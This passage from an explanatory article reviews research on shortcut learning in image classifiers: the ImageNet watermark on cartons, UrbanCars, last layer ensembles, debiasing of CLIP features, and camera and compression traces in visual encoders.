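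Removing one shortcut also strengthened another in photographs. Alavi made pictures like those in Waterbirds, with backgrounds that matched the bird 95% of the time, and added a watermark that matched 90% of the time. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst combination still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when only the background was randomised, to 85.8% when only the watermark was, and to 98.2% when both were.

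To check how much of the effect lost support explains, Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Subtracting the suppressed cue's measured effect from each image's score gave predictions that correlated at 0.85 with the actual changes in accuracy. Lost support therefore seems to explain much of the effect in this experiment. Li and colleagues reported gaps but not the size of each cue's effect on the score, so we can't separate lost support from increased reliance in their results.

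More shortcuts make the problem worse. When Alavi used eight and suppressed four, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images whose only misleading shortcuts were among the other four. Unsuppressed shortcuts were also hard to detect by counting changed answers. Randomising one of the eight rarely changed the answer because the others outweighed it, and this test detected no shortcuts in three of five seeds. Measuring changes in the score detected all eight.

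### A watermark on pictures of cartons

UrbanCars is artificial, but Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cardboard boxes (the "carton" class) have a faint watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have the watermark.

To test for reliance on this cue, the researchers put a transparent watermark across the centre of every validation photograph and called the result ImageNet-W. If a network uses the watermark to recognise cartons, its accuracy should rise on cartons and fall on everything else. The table gives some of their results, with changes in percentage points.

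| Network | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | 75.9 | −8.7 | +34 |
| SEER, pretrained on a billion Instagram images | 83.3 | −6.5 | +18 |
| MAE, a large vision transformer pretrained to fill in missing patches | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), pretrained on images with captions | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
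| Average in the main comparison | 78.6 | −10.7 | +26.7 |

The carton column is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop in accuracy. A watermark covers part of the box, so it should, if anything, make the box harder to recognise, yet accuracy on cartons rose. The overall drop has more than one possible cause. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, while its accuracy fell by 26.7, so many of its new mistakes must have been other labels, perhaps because the watermark obscured the object. The drop also depends on the watermark's design. A version with the simpler characters for the numbers one to six lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6.1 points, although accuracy on cartons still rose by 22.

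CLIP is evidence that pretraining on a huge collection doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut. It labelled the photographs without training on ImageNet, but Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP.

The evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. The researchers retrained ResNet-50's last layer on pictures redrawn in other styles, which should reduce reliance on texture. Accuracy on heavily restyled images improved, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, up from 30. Stronger reliance on the watermark is plausible, because redrawing a picture can leave the watermark's characters legible or make them stand out more. But the validation set has only 50 cartons, so the six-point difference amounts to three photographs.

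### A separate final layer for each shortcut

Because different alterations can work against each other, Li and colleagues proposed *last layer ensemble*. Like DivDis, it puts several final layers on top of shared ones. One final layer trains on ordinary pictures, and each of the others trains on pictures with a single cue altered. On UrbanCars, one trains on cars with swapped backgrounds and another on cars with swapped objects. A separate classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture most resembles, and this estimate determines how much weight each final layer's scores get.

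The method doesn't need a label for the background or object in each training picture, but its users must know which shortcuts exist and have a way to alter each one. On UrbanCars, altering them required outlines of the car and the object. The researchers also used validation pictures with labels for both shortcuts to decide when to stop training. Unlike training several networks to differ, the method can't be used to search for an unknown cue.

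With this information, the method worked well on UrbanCars: in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, and the gaps were 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. On ImageNet, the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.2 points, down from 25.4. The texture and background gaps also shrank, and ordinary accuracy barely changed.

The last layers don't explain all of the improvement. Retraining a single last layer on all the altered ImageNet pictures already reduced the watermark loss to 6.7 points. The ensemble helped more with texture, where the loss on restyled images was 61.0 points instead of 66.8.

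On UrbanCars, training the shared layers also mattered. When the researchers froze them, the gap with both shortcuts reversed was 43.3 points instead of 5.9. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, suggest why a correction near the end of a network might fail. They replaced a network's internal activity at a cue's location with the activity from a matching image without the cue. This could undo the cue's effect in earlier layers but not in later ones, after its influence had spread beyond that location.

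Late correction can still succeed. Alavi retrained only the last layer on UrbanCars, replacing both the background and the object with random ones in every picture, and got a gap of just 1.3 points. The frozen layers must have kept enough information about the car. Li and colleagues' weaker result may be partly due to how they altered backgrounds, which was by repeating a rectangle of the original scene.

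Training the whole network on exact replacements of both cues raised accuracy on Alavi's worst combination from 20.0% to 94.1%. With edits from an image generator instead, accuracy reached only 72.0%. Across the datasets with known backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. The method therefore requires an editing tool that can remove the shortcut, as well as knowledge of what the shortcut is.

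### Large pretrained models

Many image classifiers now use a large pretrained network as a fixed source of features, and that network may have learned shortcuts before anyone chose the new task. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that a version of CLIP with no training on UrbanCars classified 79.6% of images correctly when the cues matched and 36.4% when the background was reversed.

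*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra et al., 2026) tested methods that use text descriptions of shortcuts to try to remove them from CLIP's features. A simple classifier on the original features classified 38.7% of images correctly in the worst combination of car, background and object. With PRISM, which uses a language model to guess the shortcuts from the class names, this fell to 3.2%. Giving PRISM the true shortcuts raised it to only 17.7%.

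Mertia and colleagues think that removing one shortcut leaves part of the other behind because the two overlap in CLIP's features, where the directions that represent them have a cosine similarity of 0.58. But this doesn't look like a simple shift from one shortcut to the other, because even with the true descriptions, PRISM lowered the worst accuracy for both the background and the object taken separately, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 67.9%. PRISM probably also removed information about the car, as the researchers suggest.

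Their own method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcuts. It looks for pairs of pictures with different labels but very similar features. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs with different labels. Learning a transformation that pushes the features of such pairs apart raised accuracy on the worst combination to 81.2%. The method relies on the shortcuts having a large effect on CLIP's features, so it might miss a subtle one.

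### Traces of the camera

Some shortcuts are too subtle for people to see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 *encoders*, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They hid 95% of each photograph so that its subject would reveal little about the camera, then trained a linear classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. There were nine manufacturers, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on images and captions, and more than 30% with some of them.

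Ramos and colleagues tested whether the trace affects anything by using 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. They used one photograph from a pair to search a collection for its partner. Some encoders found the partner almost every time when the other photographs in the collection came from the partner's type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the search photograph.

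In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues tested where this sensitivity comes from. They suspected that photographers tend to use different cameras and settings for different subjects. Football photographers, for example, often use long lenses. To control such a correlation, the researchers compressed every ImageNet training photograph with one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how often the setting matched the class. ResNet-50 networks trained on stronger correlations were more sensitive to compression and did worse on the original test photographs. They also became better at detecting resizing and camera manufacturer, though the researchers had manipulated neither.

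The researchers then used real camera data, selecting three sets of 6.4 million from about 40 million captioned web photographs with camera information. In the three sets, the association between a photograph's subject and the camera's manufacturer and settings was 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The type of camera interfered most with networks trained on the set with the strongest association.

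These traces can change object labels, but the effect is modest in an ordinary network. Stojnić and colleagues labelled each test photograph by comparing it with similar training photographs. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 points depending on whether the test photograph's JPEG setting matched that of training photographs from the correct class or from other classes. The direct evidence on cameras comes from the search for matching scenes, where camera type changed the success rate by 3.5 points. That test measures similarity between photographs, so it doesn't show how many object labels a different camera would change.

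Suppressing one trace also reduced the effects of the others. The researchers added a linear layer to the trained ResNet-50 and adjusted it to hide the JPEG setting. The effect of compression on object labels fell from 2.7 to 0.8 points, the effect of resizing from 4.2 to 2.3, and the effect of the camera on the search from 3.5 to 2.3. Ordinary accuracy fell by one point. Training with blurred, recoloured and greyscale pictures had similar benefits.

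Stojnić and colleagues say this contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that suppressing one shortcut strengthens others. Both results could hold if the effect depends on the kind of cue. Compression, resizing and cameras all leave fine patterns in the pixels, so a change that hides one may hide the rest. A street and a fire hydrant have much less in common, so hiding one is less likely to hide the other. The camera study also didn't measure whether reliance on backgrounds or nearby objects increased.

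Some evidence suggests that training a model against some visible shortcuts can also help it with others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of some patterns improved answers on others but reduced overall performance.
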